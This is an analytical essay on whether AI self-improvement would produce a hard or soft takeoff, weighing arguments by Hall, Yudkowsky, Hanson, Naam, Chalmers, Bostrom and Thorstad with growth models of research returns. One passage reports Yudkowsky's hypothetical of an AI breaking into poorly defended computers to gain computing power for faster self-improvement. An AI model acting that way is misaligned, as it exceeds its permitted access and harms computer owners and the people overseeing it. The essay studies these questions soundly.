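Neither Kurzweil nor Moravec was known for predicting a sudden takeoff. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularised the idea of a technological singularity, sorted books on the subject into soft and hard takeoffs and put theirs under soft.

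### Hall's case for a slower loop

J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist who worked on nanotechnology, used the same ideas to argue against a hard takeoff. He presented the argument at AGI-08, a 2008 conference on artificial general intelligence, and repeated it in 2009 in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3*. The argument has one part about a single AI and another about a large group.

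Hall first considers an AI of human ability that tries to improve itself alone. He estimates that about 30,000 people in the United States work in fields related to cognitive science, and he supposes that together they improve AI at the pace of Moore's law, which he takes to be 60 percent a year. An AI that contributed no more than one of these researchers would therefore improve itself by at most 0.002 percent a year. Hall argues that it would do much better to work as an accountant and spend its salary on new hardware, which gets 60 percent better each year. The AI could improve itself faster as it became more capable, but everyone else would speed up too, so the point at which working alone became the better choice would keep moving away. Hall adds that the conclusion would hold even if 300 people were enough to sustain Moore's law.

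This is a good argument against one old picture of takeoff, in which a lone program in a basement overtakes the world by rewriting itself. But it doesn't establish a limit on how fast AI as a whole can improve. An AI that buys its improvements gets them as fast as the market produces them, which may be very fast if the market consists of millions of AI researchers. The argument also has little bearing on a large AI developer, which can run many copies of its best system and so doesn't have to choose between using it for research and using it for accountancy.

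Hall then imagines that all 30,000 researchers hand their jobs to 30,000 AI copies and spend their salaries on running them. Falling hardware prices increase the number of copies at the pace of Moore's law. Hall supposes that the AI researchers also make their own software more efficient at the same pace. Together the two improvements give twice the growth rate of Moore's law, and in ten years the 30,000 copies become the equivalent of about 5 billion human researchers. Hall calls this an upper bound on the speed of self-improvement.

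The figure of 5 billion is right only if "60 percent a year" is compounded continuously, which makes computing power double every 14 months. Under the more usual meanings of Moore's law, the figure is much smaller.

| Pace of hardware, and of software | Combined growth per year | Human equivalents after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 60% a year, compounded continuously | 3.3× | 4.9 billion |
| 60% a year, compounded annually | 2.6× | 360 million |
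| Doubling every two years | 2× | 31 million |

Even the lowest figure is a thousandfold increase in a decade, so Hall was not predicting stagnation, but none of the figures amounts to a hard takeoff.

The larger problem is that Hall holds the rate of improvement constant. In his example, 30,000 researchers double the efficiency of the software in 14 months, and ten years later 5 billion researchers still take 14 months to double it. Yet his calculation for the single AI gives each researcher a fixed share of progress, so if 30,000 researchers produce a 60 percent improvement each year, 60,000 should produce more. Earlier in the essay, Hall himself expects a growing number of AI minds to increase the rate of progress, but he leaves this effect out of the calculation that is supposed to give the upper bound.

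Hall's constant rate could still be correct if software became harder to improve at the right speed. In each 14-month period, hardware and software both double, so the number of researchers quadruples. For the next software doubling to take as long as the last, it must require four times as much research. The returns to research effort, *r*, would then be 0.5. The table below keeps his starting figures and hardware growth, and changes only how quickly software gets harder to improve.

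| Research needed for each software doubling, compared with the last | *r* | When the AI researchers equal 5 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Four times as much | 0.5 | after 10 years |
| Twice as much | 1 | after just under 4 years |
| The same | no limit | within 14 months |

The last row goes to infinity after 14 months, so it isn't a realistic forecast. It takes Hall's own figure for what one researcher contributes and applies it to the growing number of researchers. Hall gives several reasons to expect slower growth: most technologies level off eventually, exponential trends often need a fundamentally new approach to continue, and the slowest component of a computer holds back the rest. These are reasonable grounds to doubt the faster rows, but they don't make the first row an upper bound. The first row is one possible outcome, and it depends on how quickly software research gets harder.

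### Chip makers already use their own chips

A common objection is that computers already help design better computers, and this has not caused an explosion. Intel's engineers use computers that run on Intel's chips to design the next generation of chips, and the result has only been Moore's law. People who raise this objection question why adding AI would change that.

In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky compares Intel to an investor. Someone who buys a single $10,000 bond and spends the $500 interest each year has used money to make money, but their wealth compounds only if they keep reinvesting the interest. To find out which case Intel resembles, he proposes giving its engineers much better or worse computers and seeing how much their progress changes. He guesses that Moore's law's 18-month doubling time would lengthen to perhaps 19 months with computers from 1998, ten years out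 of date when he wrote, and shorten to perhaps 17 months with sealed boxes containing computers from 2018. If the engineers were instead software running on the chips, chips six doublings ahead would make them work 64 times as fast.

A former Intel employee, signing as Jed, replied in the comments that the guess about Intel was wrong. Engineers there relied on physics simulations to find the paths that limited a chip's speed, and they were often short of computing power to run them. Jed estimated that with computers from ten years in the future, a design cycle would run hundreds of times faster. Manufacturing, which limits the number of transistors on a chip, would speed up much less, because developing a new process takes a lot of physical experimentation. Yudkowsky admitted that he hadn't known how heavily chip design depended on such simulations.

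The correction removes part of his answer, since computers seem to have been important to Moore's law. But the main reply to the Intel objection is that the engineers' brains never got faster. If half of a two-year design cycle is human thinking, even infinitely fast computers can only shorten the cycle to one year. In the loop behind Moore's law, computers got faster while human thinking stayed at the same speed, so we can't infer from it what would happen if both sped up.

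Jed's account also partly supports the sceptics. Design cycles had stayed about the same length while computers became hundreds of times faster, because chips became hundreds of times more complex. Intel's engineers needed much better tools just to keep the same pace. If AI researchers face problems that grow more complex in the same way, some or all of their extra speed will go into maintaining the same pace.

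Dvorsky and Naam discuss a broader form of the objection in *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?* Naam describes corporations as superhuman intelligences that already work to increase their own abilities, but don't seem to have had a fast takeoff. A corporation can do things that no individual can, but it is made of people, so it can double its research staff only by finding, paying and training more of them. It can't copy its best engineer overnight or run the whole department at twice the speed. Naam's example is fair evidence that being more capable than one human isn't enough for an explosion, but it is weaker evidence about organisations whose staff are software.

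Princeton CITP calls Moore's law the best historical analogy for the growth of machine intelligence and expects exponential growth without an explosion. The prediction may be right, but the analogy, like Kurzweil's forecast, relies on a historical rate that depended on human engineers.

### Fizzle or explosion

Yudkowsky did not think faster chips would be the main cause of a takeoff. In *Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he calls hardware improvement "in some ways the least interesting factor here". He was more interested in AI that rewrites its own algorithms. He expected that this process would either quickly peter out, because each improvement led to too few others, or explode. A soft takeoff would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he thought unlikely.

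Yudkowsky also describes ways for an AI to speed up suddenly without better chips. Suppose an AI runs on a thousand processors and would need fifty years to make its planned improvements. It then gains 10,000 times as much computing power by breaking into poorly defended computers or renting them. Even if this made it only ten times as fast, the improvements would take five years, and every later improvement would also run on the larger supply. He thinks an AI that learned to do AI theory as well as human researchers would make another jump. He contrasts both jumps with human evolution, in which brains took about five million years to grow fivefold.

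The jump in computing power is easy to imagine, but it happens only once, and the AI still has to keep improving afterward. Whether it does depends on the claim about exactly the right returns, which readers immediately challenged. One called it a false dichotomy, because a growth rate can take any value and nothing special separates slow growth from fast. Another objected that if the path of a takeoff is too complicated to calculate, as Yudkowsky says, then he cannot rule out one that lasts six months or longer. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't need to predict the path to know that a takeoff on a human timescale was unlikely, because most possible speeds are either much slower or much faster.

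Moravec's equation suggests that a wide range of values of *p* would produce neither a fizzle nor a hard takeoff, though some of them eventually lead to an infinity. Suppose the first doubling takes three months, roughly the current pace when hardware and software are counted together. Ten doublings then take over a year for every *p* below about 1.4, and two and a half years at *p* = 1. The commenter who raised the question of timescales also pointed out that AI progress begins at a human pace rather than a random one, because people do the early work of improving it.

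### Hanson on tools, trade and history

Hanson, an economist, asked when similar loops had produced a takeoff in the past. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the whole exchange. It opens with an imaginary company called UberTool, which tells investors that it will improve a set of tools, use those tools to improve one another, and keep everything secret until it can dominate most industries. Hanson asks what evidence would persuade anyone to believe the company. He says that tools have always helped to make better tools, but that such bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and that at most three in history were large enough to change the growth rate of the world economy.

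Hanson's best example is Douglas Engelbart, who invented the mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would make his team better at building tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate hypertext, video conferencing and shared work over a network, decades before most people used them. If a small group with a head start could get far ahead of everyone else, this one should have had a chance. Yet it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, and its tools don't seem to have made it exceptionally productive, even at making tools. Hanson concludes that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that these usually come from a large community of builders and users.

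Yudkowsky argues that Engelbart's loop was weak because Engelbart "wasn't running on his own chips". A better text editor made the team a little more efficient but left their minds as they were, so each improvement contributed only slightly to the next. This is the same reply as in the Intel case, and again it explains why the loop was weak without showing that an AI's loop would be strong.

Hanson's second argument is that a takeoff would probably involve many AI systems and companies that trade, copy one another's ideas and adopt common standards, as happened with farming and industry. Groups that share improvements would then usually beat a project that tries to do everything itself. Yudkowsky thought this unlikely because AI systems with different designs would struggle to exchange what they had learned. Two systems might both learn about apples but each store the knowledge in a form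 the other couldn't read. Hanson answered that this described academic prototypes, and that commercial developers put much more effort into compatibility. Later practice supports Hanson on this point, since developers now routinely train one model to imitate another.

But sharing mainly affects who gains from a takeoff and how unequally. A hundred companies that exchange every discovery could improve together as quickly as one secretive company, or faster. Hanson's evidence on trade therefore counts against a single AI taking over the world, and much less against a fast takeoff. His evidence on growth rates is more relevant to speed, though it is mixed. Most bursts of improvement fizzled, but the few that succeeded made the world economy grow much faster than before.

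Hanson's reply to the model of researchers who run on their own chips is more damaging. He pointed out that factors can encourage one another's growth in a loop without the growth accelerating. He also called the model "extremely stark" because it leaves out things that even the simplest economic models of growth include. Yudkowsky said he had never meant it as a realistic forecast, and agreed that with weak enough returns, feeding improvements back into the research would make progress slower than before. By the end of the exchange, both accepted that a loop could speed up or fizzle, but they still disagreed about the size of the returns, and neither had a measurement of them.

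## Whether intelligence gets harder to build faster than its designers improve

People who doubt a hard takeoff and people who expect one can agree that each improvement in AI will be harder to find than the last. They disagree about whether the AI searching for the next improvement will have improved enough to make up for the added difficulty. Evidence that AI research is getting harder can't settle the dispute by itself, because the answer depends on how the difficulty compares with the designer's ability.

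Two exponents express the comparison. Let the total effort needed to reach intelligence *I* be *I*^*p*, and let a designer of intelligence *I* do work in proportion to *I*^*q* per unit of time. If *p* is 2, an AI twice as intelligent takes four times as much effort to build. If *q* is 2, a designer twice as intelligent gets four times as much done. (In the growth equation of the earlier sections, *p* stood for the overall strength of the feedback. Here it stands only for difficulty.)

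### Naam's calculation

Naam's *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* (2014) called a hard takeoff "almost certainly wrong", arguing that most real problems get harder much faster than they get bigger. His example is computational chemistry. Exact simulation is impractical for systems with more than a few electrons, and even the fastest approximate methods need four times as much computing for a system twice as large. Naam supposed that designing intelligence might also be a problem whose difficulty grows with the square of its size (*p* = 2). Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes his original wording, in which an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a new AI only 70 percent as intelligent as itself.

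The 70 percent seems to come from the square root of 2. An AI of intelligence 2 does two units of work, which produce an intelligence of 1.41, about 70 percent of 2. But this assumes that the human team, with an intelligence of 1, could only build an AI of intelligence 1, and in the example the team builds one of intelligence 2. If difficulty grows as the square of intelligence, the team must have done four units of work. An AI twice as intelligent does eight units in the same time, and the square root of 8 is 2.83, so the successor is 41 percent more intelligent than its designer. Naam's updated post gives the corrected figure of 40 percent, followed by 19 percent for the next generation.

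The corrected sequence runs 1, 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and so on, and never passes 4. Naam concludes that the first AI could at most double its intelligence, which he calls "not a takeoff".

Gwern objected to the 70 percent figure because an AI can copy itself, and so can always produce a successor 100 percent as intelligent with almost no effort. The same objection applies to the corrected sequence. An AI of intelligence 4 does 16 units of work per round, which is exactly the effort needed to build an AI of intelligence 4 from nothing, so it spends the whole round recreating itself. The ceiling exists only because every designer starts from nothing and has the same fixed time to finish. But software developers keep the code, training methods and experimental results of the previous version, and they can continue working if they haven't finished.

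Even with a fresh start each time, the ceiling can be very high. Paul Baumbart, a reader of Naam's blog, graphed the sequence for several levels of difficulty, and Naam concluded from the graph that there is no takeoff unless difficulty grows linearly or almost linearly. At *p* = 1.5, the sequence stops at 8 times the intelligence of the human team. At *p* = 1.1, it passes 1,000 times in the 25th round and stops at 2,048 times. Gwern argues that a takeoff can matter even if intelligence doesn't grow without limit, since growth could stop far above the human level.

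### If each designer continues the last one's work

The following derivation changes Naam's model in one respect, which is that work accumulates. The total effort so far is *I*^*p*, and the designer adds to it at a rate of *k* × *I*^*q*, where *k* is a constant. Raising *I* by a small amount takes *p* × *I*^(*p*−1) times that amount of effort. Dividing the rate of work by this cost gives the growth of intelligence:

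increase in *I* per unit of time = (*k*/*p*) × *I*^(*q* − *p* + 1)

| Difficulty and output | Growth of intelligence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *q* below *p* − 1 | Slower than linear | *p* = 3, *q* = 1 |
| *q* = *p* − 1 | Linear | *p* = 2, *q* = 1 |
| *q* between *p* − 1 and *p* | Between linear and exponential | *p* = 1.5, *q* = 1 |
| *q* = *p* | Exponential | *p* = 1, *q* = 1 |
| *q* above *p* | Singular | *p* = 1.5, *q* = 2 |

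The second row shows Naam's case. The next table follows that case round by round, assuming each AI hands over to its successor at the end of a round.

| Round | Intelligence if each designer starts afresh | Intelligence if work accumulates |
|---|---|---|
| Human team | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.83 | 3.46 |
| 3 | 3.36 | 5.08 |
| 4 | 3.67 | 6.80 |
| 5 | 3.83 | 8.57 |
| 10 | 3.99 | 17.8 |

When work accumulates, intelligence has no ceiling, but it does not explode. It rises by nearly two units a round, so each doubling takes about twice as long as the one before, and a thousandfold gain takes about 500 rounds. Naam was wrong about the ceiling but right that squared difficulty prevents a takeoff if *q* is 1. Both versions of the model have the same threshold, *q* = *p*. If a designer twice as intelligent got four times as much done, for instance because it wasted less time on bad ideas,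 intelligence could grow exponentially even with squared difficulty.

The ratio *q*/*p* plays the same role here as the returns to research effort, *r*, in models of software progress. Naam's case corresponds to an *r* of 0.5. Later writers use a milder definition of failure than his. *the ai explosion might never happen*, a LessWrong post, describes a "software fizzle", in which doublings continue but each takes longer than the last, and a "software singularity", in which each takes less time. It adds that the returns would worsen before anything became infinite, so even a software singularity would eventually become a fizzle.

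### Shortcuts, more computers and slow tests

Gwern's other replies to Naam concern the analogy with chemistry. Theorems about how fast a problem's difficulty grows usually describe the worst case and an exact answer, and most practical work requires neither. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities quickly becomes intractable as the list grows, yet by 2007 people had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05 percent of the best possible length. Naam listed protein folding among the problems that had stayed hard even though a dollar bought trillions of times more computing than in the 1950s. Gwern points to AlphaFold 2, an AI system that later learned to predict the shapes of proteins without simulating every atom. These cases show that a useful solution can be much easier to find than an exact one, but designing a better AI could still have a high *p* for other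 reasons.

Gwern also objects that Naam fixes the amount of computation per round. The same relationship can describe how much more computation each doubling of intelligence takes, in which case growth can continue as long as the AI can get more computers. This is a good argument against the claim that AI could never get far beyond the human level, but it is weaker support for a hard takeoff, because building data centres is slow and a company can rent extra chips only once.

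The novelist William Hertling agrees with Naam that there will be no hard takeoff, and adds that testing would also slow an AI's self-improvement. He imagines a first AI that occupies 10,000 computers and has 1,000 ideas for improving itself. Each idea takes ten hours of training, one hour of assessment and one hour of checking that nothing else has got worse. Testing them one after another takes 12,000 hours, or about 1.4 years. The AI can't run many tests in parallel because it already uses all its computers.

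Hertling's calculation depends heavily on the AI's judgement. If it could tell in advance which 100 of the ideas were worth testing, the round would take seven weeks. A more capable AI might also learn something from a smaller test. Better designers can therefore save time even when each test takes as long as before, though they can't eliminate testing entirely. The assumption that one AI fills all its owner's computers is also out of date, since companies now run many copies of their best models at once.

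Hertling expects a soft takeoff that doesn't require AI to design anything better than itself. If computing power doubles every 18 months, an AI that first needed 10,000 computers will need about 100 after ten years and one after twenty. By then, 10,000 computers could run 10,000 copies of it. This process takes decades, but it doesn't depend on how hard it is to build a more intelligent mind.

### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

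Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that more intelligent systems are proportionately better at designing intelligent systems, means that *q* is at least as large as *p*. If every designer has the same amount of time and starts from scratch, a designer that is 10 percent more intelligent can build a successor that is better by about 10 × *q*/*p* percent. In Chalmers's example of how the thesis could fail, gains shrink from 10 percent to 5 and then 2.5, as they do when *p* is twice *q*. Naam's gains of 41, 19 and 9 percent roughly halve for the same reason.

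In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016) gives a similar example, in which each generation adds half as much as the one before and AI never gets beyond twice its starting intelligence. He expects diminishing returns because new AI methods have often improved quickly at first and then stalled. That describes many individual methods well, but the field as a whole hasn't stalled. Since 2024, the best scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index have risen faster than before. But compute and spending also grew enormously over the same period, so the faster rise isn't evidence of strong returns.

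To support the thesis, Chalmers argues that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person seems small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. The philosopher David Thorstad raises two objections in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), a critique of the growth assumptions behind an intelligence explosion. First, the example comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns stay high through many generations. Second, it confuses intelligence with the ability to design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. If we measure design ability by results, Turing's was far above average, so the initial difference wasn't small.

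Both objections are sound. Chalmers can partly answer the second, because his argument also works with any ability that helps produce more of itself, such as programming. Walsh doubts that being good at a task helps a system improve how it learns the task. In 2016 he could point out that people had made all the improvements to deep learning, with no help from the speech recognition networks built with it. AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, so this example no longer holds in general. His doubt remains, because an AI could get much better at writing code without improving as much at choosing what research to do.

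The proportionality thesis also leaves out how long each generation takes. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) describes the first nuclear reactor, which physicists started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes because it depended on a small share of neutrons that appeared late. If the immediate neutrons alone had supplied the same 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, which is 1,200 times as fast for the same return per generation. The arithmetic applies to any process that feeds on its own output, though Yudkowsky doesn't suggest that AI resembles uranium.

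### Bostrom's recalcitrance

Bostrom calls the designers' effort "optimization power" and the difficulty of the task "recalcitrance", meaning the effort needed to add one more unit of intelligence. In his model, intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimization power divided by recalcitrance.

The table below shows what three assumptions about recalcitrance imply when optimization power is proportional to intelligence (*q* = 1) and the AI does all the design work.

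| Recalcitrance | Effort for each doubling, compared with the last | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Falls in proportion as intelligence rises | The same | Singular |
| Constant (*p* = 1) | Twice as much | Exponential |
| Rises in proportion to intelligence (*p* = 2) | Four times as much | Linear |

Even with the "constant" recalcitrance in the middle row, each doubling of intelligence takes twice as much effort as the last, because it adds twice as many units.

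Bostrom's fastest model uses the first row. According to Thorstad, intelligence in this model doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. These figures assume that people and the AI contribute equally at the start and that the people's contribution then stays constant. To justify falling recalcitrance, Bostrom supposes that a roughly constant effort has doubled the capacity of AI systems every 18 months, in line with Moore's law and improvements in software. If that were true, each doubling would have taken the same effort.

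Thorstad rejects both parts of this supposition. The effort behind Moore's law rose steeply, and more transistors don't mean proportionately more intelligence. Transistors per chip rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. His criticism removes the support for Bostrom's fastest model, but the weaker condition that *q* exceeds *p* could still hold, and that is enough for doublings to get shorter.

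Most of Bostrom's other reasons for expecting low recalcitrance describe ways an AI could improve quickly for a while. For instance, an AI that had learned from a small collection of texts could go on to read the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad accepts that this would help, but notes that humanity already has the library's contents and has made only limited progress with them. Bostrom also suggests that a single insight into software might be enough to produce superintelligence. Thorstad agrees that this is possible but says Bostrom gives no evidence that it is likely.

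Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, analyses the bottom row. He assumes that optimization power and recalcitrance both rise linearly with intelligence, and finds that the growth of intelligence settles at a constant rate. He thinks recalcitrance may well rise, because a system would make the easiest improvements first and then have to search longer for the rest. But rising recalcitrance alone doesn't imply linear growth. If recalcitrance rose only as the square root of intelligence while optimization power still rose linearly, growth would be faster than linear. If optimization power rose as the square of intelligence, growth would be exponential even if recalcitrance rose linearly, as Benthall assumes.

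To estimate the difficulty of a specific ability, Benthall considers prediction, which he regards as part of almost any kind of intelligence. In his model, a system starts with prior beliefs and updates them on data according to the rules of probability. It can improve in four ways:

1. It can calculate more accurately, but not better than perfectly.
2. It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
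3. It can start from better prior beliefs, but it has no intelligent way of choosing them without data.
4. It can get better data, for which it has to interact with the world.

Benthall concludes that a system can't improve its predictions very far just by rewriting itself. This limits an isolated program, but we can infer little from it about how close present systems are to the limit. Two systems with the same data and hardware can learn very different amounts, so better training methods are worth looking for. AI companies also don't isolate their systems from data or experiments. Benthall says that his argument isn't decisive, and that the cost of getting more data and hardware depends on the system's surroundings.

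### How much harder research gets

Thorstad's more general case against an intelligence explosion starts with the burden of proof. Many quantities have grown at an accelerating rate and then stopped. In 1960, a model of world population projected that it would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Thorstad argues that anyone who expects intelligence to accelerate through several factors of ten needs strong evidence that it won't slow down in the same way. This seems right, though it weakens confident forecasts more than the claim that a hard takeoff is possible, which he doesn't deny.

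Thorstad's main evidence is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, so the easy catches go first. An inflation-adjusted billion dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research wouldn't escape this, because the easy ideas run out no matter who does the research.

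This evidence is about *p*, and the size of the effect matters as much as its direction. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors per chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. If research productivity fell eighteenfold over those doublings, each one took only about 14 percent more research than the one before. If every doubling had also doubled the amount of research done, as it might if the researchers ran on the chips, each would have taken 43 percent less time than the last. So in the best-known example of ideas getting harder to find, they got harder slowly enough for such a loop to accelerate.

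The calculation doesn't show that AI research behaves the same way, because chips are a different problem and doubling the transistors might not double the research. The drug figures look much worse, but we can't calculate *p* from them because nobody knows how many doublings of anything the new drugs represent. In both cases, a fall in productivity means little for takeoff until we compare it with the improvement that came with it.

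Thorstad also argues that a few slow steps can limit how much a whole process speeds up. If steps that take up a tenth of the time can't be made faster, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. On the rough figures given earlier, a one-year takeoff would require software to progress more than five times as fast as now, and a six-month takeoff almost twelve times. A tenfold limit would rule out the six-month takeoff but not the one-year takeoff. If the slow steps took up half the time, the limit would be twofold, which would rule out both.

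### Evidence from human evolution

Yudkowsky agrees that the question is quantitative. He says the size of the returns can't be derived from a general law, because different kinds of investment have had very different returns. He looks for evidence in the evolution of the human brain, the only process that has produced human-level intelligence.

Yudkowsky treats natural selection as a designer whose method, random mutation without foresight, stayed much the same over the last few million years. If each gain in intelligence had been much harder than the one before, human evolution should have slowed sharply. Instead, it took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and about 1.8 million from there to *Homo sapiens*. Brain size appears to have grown at a steady or slightly increasing rate. Yudkowsky infers that designers who became more capable as they worked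 would make the same gains faster and faster.

Even if we accept the graph as a measure of intelligence, the inference also needs an assumption about *q*. A straight line under constant effort means that *p* is 1. Improving designers would then produce exponential progress if *q* were also 1, and doublings would get shorter only if *q* were greater than 1. If the graph curved upward, a somewhat smaller *q* would be enough.

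The human brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. If a mutation lets a brain do the same thinking with fewer cells, natural selection can favour either a smaller brain that saves energy or a brain that does more thinking. Our ancestors' brains grew, and human brains are now about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky concludes that in human evolution, better algorithms in the brain made extra brain tissue more valuable, much as more efficient lighting can lead people to spend more on light. He adds that the gains did not require brains a hundred times as large, which counts against the idea that every step in intelligence takes exponentially more hardware.

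The evidence remains indirect for several reasons:

- **Fossils record the size of skulls, not intelligence.** Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees lies in how their brains work, which leaves little trace in bone.
- **The effort may not have been constant.** Once our ancestors competed mainly through intelligence, natural selection probably acted on it more strongly. If the effort rose, a steady rate of progress could conceal rising difficulty.
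- **Evolution and engineering find different things hard.** Engineers use freely rotating wheels everywhere, while evolution has almost never produced one.
- **Natural selection did not become a better designer as brains improved.** The fossil record may contain information about *p*, but it contains none about *q*.
- **The record stops at human intelligence.** A hard takeoff depends on how difficult it is to go further.

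Yudkowsky replies to some of these points, and he answers the second with population genetics. A mutation that raises fitness by 3 percent has about a 6 percent chance of spreading to everyone in a population of 500,000, and takes about 875 generations to do so. Less useful mutations are less likely to spread and take longer. He argues that human evolution would have nearly stopped if the benefit of each mutation had fallen sharply. This limits how far the benefits for survival and reproduction can have fallen, but those aren't the same as benefits for thinking. Yudkowsky concedes that if people strongly preferred mates who seemed even slightly more intelligent, small gains in intelligence would have brought disproportionately large reproductive benefits.

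He argues that engineers can plan ahead and so should find every stage easier than evolution did. He admits that this doesn't settle how difficulty changes from one stage to the next, because the steps up to *Homo erectus* might be much easier for engineers than for evolution, and the remaining steps only slightly easier. He would be "astonished" if that were so, since human brains look like enlarged chimpanzee brains with relatively small changes. He also sees no reason for difficulty to rise suddenly just above the human level, which is simply the point evolution happened to reach. That is a reasonable argument against a sudden rise there, but it doesn't establish how quickly difficulty increases beyond that point.

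Another possible bias arises because only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to study its evolution. Even if it was extraordinarily unlikely to evolve, we would still find that it had happened here. Yudkowsky argues that this matters more for the early history of life than for the last few million years, because such an improbable step is unlikely to have occurred in so short an interval.

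Gwern interprets similar facts in the opposite way. A house mouse has about 71 million neurons, a cat 760 million and a human 86 billion. A cat has about eleven times as many neurons as a mouse but isn't obviously eleven times as good at anything, so Gwern concludes that nature already shows diminishing returns. Gwern's point is that humans took over the planet anyway. The two writers hardly disagree about the animals, but they have no common measure of how much more intelligent a human is than a cat.

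### The choice of scale

Whether returns diminish depends partly on how one measures intelligence. Walsh points out that exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts as one point. Chalmers says that if his argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on some other measure. He therefore requires a measure that fits our ordinary sense of intelligence well enough for "far superhuman" to mean something.

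Some changes of scale are harmless. Replacing each intelligence score with its square, so that a 3 becomes a 9, halves both *p* and *q* and leaves *q*/*p* the same. Linear growth is no longer linear on the new scale, but doublings that were getting longer still get longer. A logarithmic scale changes more. It turns exponential growth into linear growth, although singular growth still reaches infinity on the same date. On a test with a maximum of 100 percent, even singular growth would appear to level off.

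The choice affects Thorstad's claim that intelligence rises much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites research in which exponentially more computing power produced only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil. But chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply the expected odds by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. The same advantage can look modest or overwhelming depending on the measure. In Gwern's comparison of the chess program Komodo with Magnus Carlsen at his peak, Komodo's rating was 476 points higher, which gives it an expected score of 94 percent in a single game and, ignoring draws, about a 99.8 percent chance of winning a five-game match.

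Comparisons with computing power also leave out improvements in software. Yudkowsky notes that Deep Rybka 3, a later chess program, was rated about 500 points above Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov, while using less than a quarter of the computing power.

Thorstad invites anyone who dislikes his measures to suggest others that show exponential growth. METR's time horizon is now one, though it has grown more slowly than effective compute. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year and the time horizon grows between 3.3-fold and eightfold, doubling effective compute raises the time horizon by 36 to 70 percent. Thorstad is right that the gain is less than proportional, but it is much larger than a logarithmic relationship would suggest. As with the squared scores, a less-than-proportional relationship of this kind doesn't rule out acceleration.

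The most useful scale for takeoff measures AI's ability to do AI research, and the graph in Naam's second post uses it. If an AI scores twice as high when it does twice as much research in the same time, *q* is 1 by definition. The dispute is then entirely about *p*, the effort it takes to build a better researcher. The chemistry analogy gives no particular reason to set *p* to 2 on this scale, because the size of a molecule has no obvious counterpart in the amount of research an AI can do. But researchers can estimate *p* by comparing how much work went into past improvements with how much more research the improved systems could do.

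## Measuring the returns to AI research

To compare past research effort with past improvement, researchers use the growth equation introduced earlier, which the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the economy as a whole:

growth rate of *A* = *θ* × *A*^(−*β*) × *E*^*λ*

*A* is again the efficiency of the software and *E* is research effort. If *β* is 0.5, the same team improves the software half as fast, in percentage terms, once the software is four times as good. If *λ* is 0.5, a team has to be four times as large to make progress twice as fast. The returns to research effort, *r*, are *λ* divided by *β*. (Ord also uses the letter *r*, but for a different quantity, so his values aren't comparable with the ones below.)

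### Why the threshold is 1

When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, *E* rises in proportion to *A*, so the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(*λ*−*β*). Each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^(*λ*−*β*), and the next doubling takes 2^(*β*−*λ*) times as long as the last. Doublings get shorter if *λ* is larger than *β*, which means *r* is above 1 when *β* is positive.

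If ideas did not get harder to find, *β* would be zero or negative. Progress would then accelerate for any positive *λ*, and the ratio would not be a useful test.

Researchers can estimate *r* before AI takes over the research. When software improves at a steady rate while research effort keeps growing, the extra effort must be just enough to offset the rising difficulty. The value of *r* is then the number of times software has doubled divided by the number of times effort has doubled. If software efficiency triples each year, *r* is above 1 only if research effort less than triples. It would be about 1.6 if effort doubled each year, and about 2.7 if effort grew by 50% each year. The calculation doesn't require separate values for *λ* and *β*, which are much harder to determine.

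A burst of fast progress is possible even if *r* is below 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives an example in which AI has just taken over the research and the first doubling of software takes a month. If *r* is 0.7 and *λ* is 1, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, but software still improves about 32-fold in ten months. A thousandfold gain would take about four and a half years. With an *r* of 3, it would take less than three months.

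### Research productivity in chips and corn

The 18-fold fall in semiconductor research productivity that Thorstad cites comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), who found falling research productivity almost everywhere they looked in the economy. In an earlier version (2017), they explain how they measured the research effort behind Moore's law. They added up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip equipment, then divided the total by the wage of highly skilled workers to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or between 8-fold and 26-fold under other reasonable ways of counting.

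An 18-fold rise in effort is about 4.2 doublings, compared with about 21 doublings of transistors per chip, so *r* is about 5. Even the 26-fold rise gives an *r* of about 4.6.

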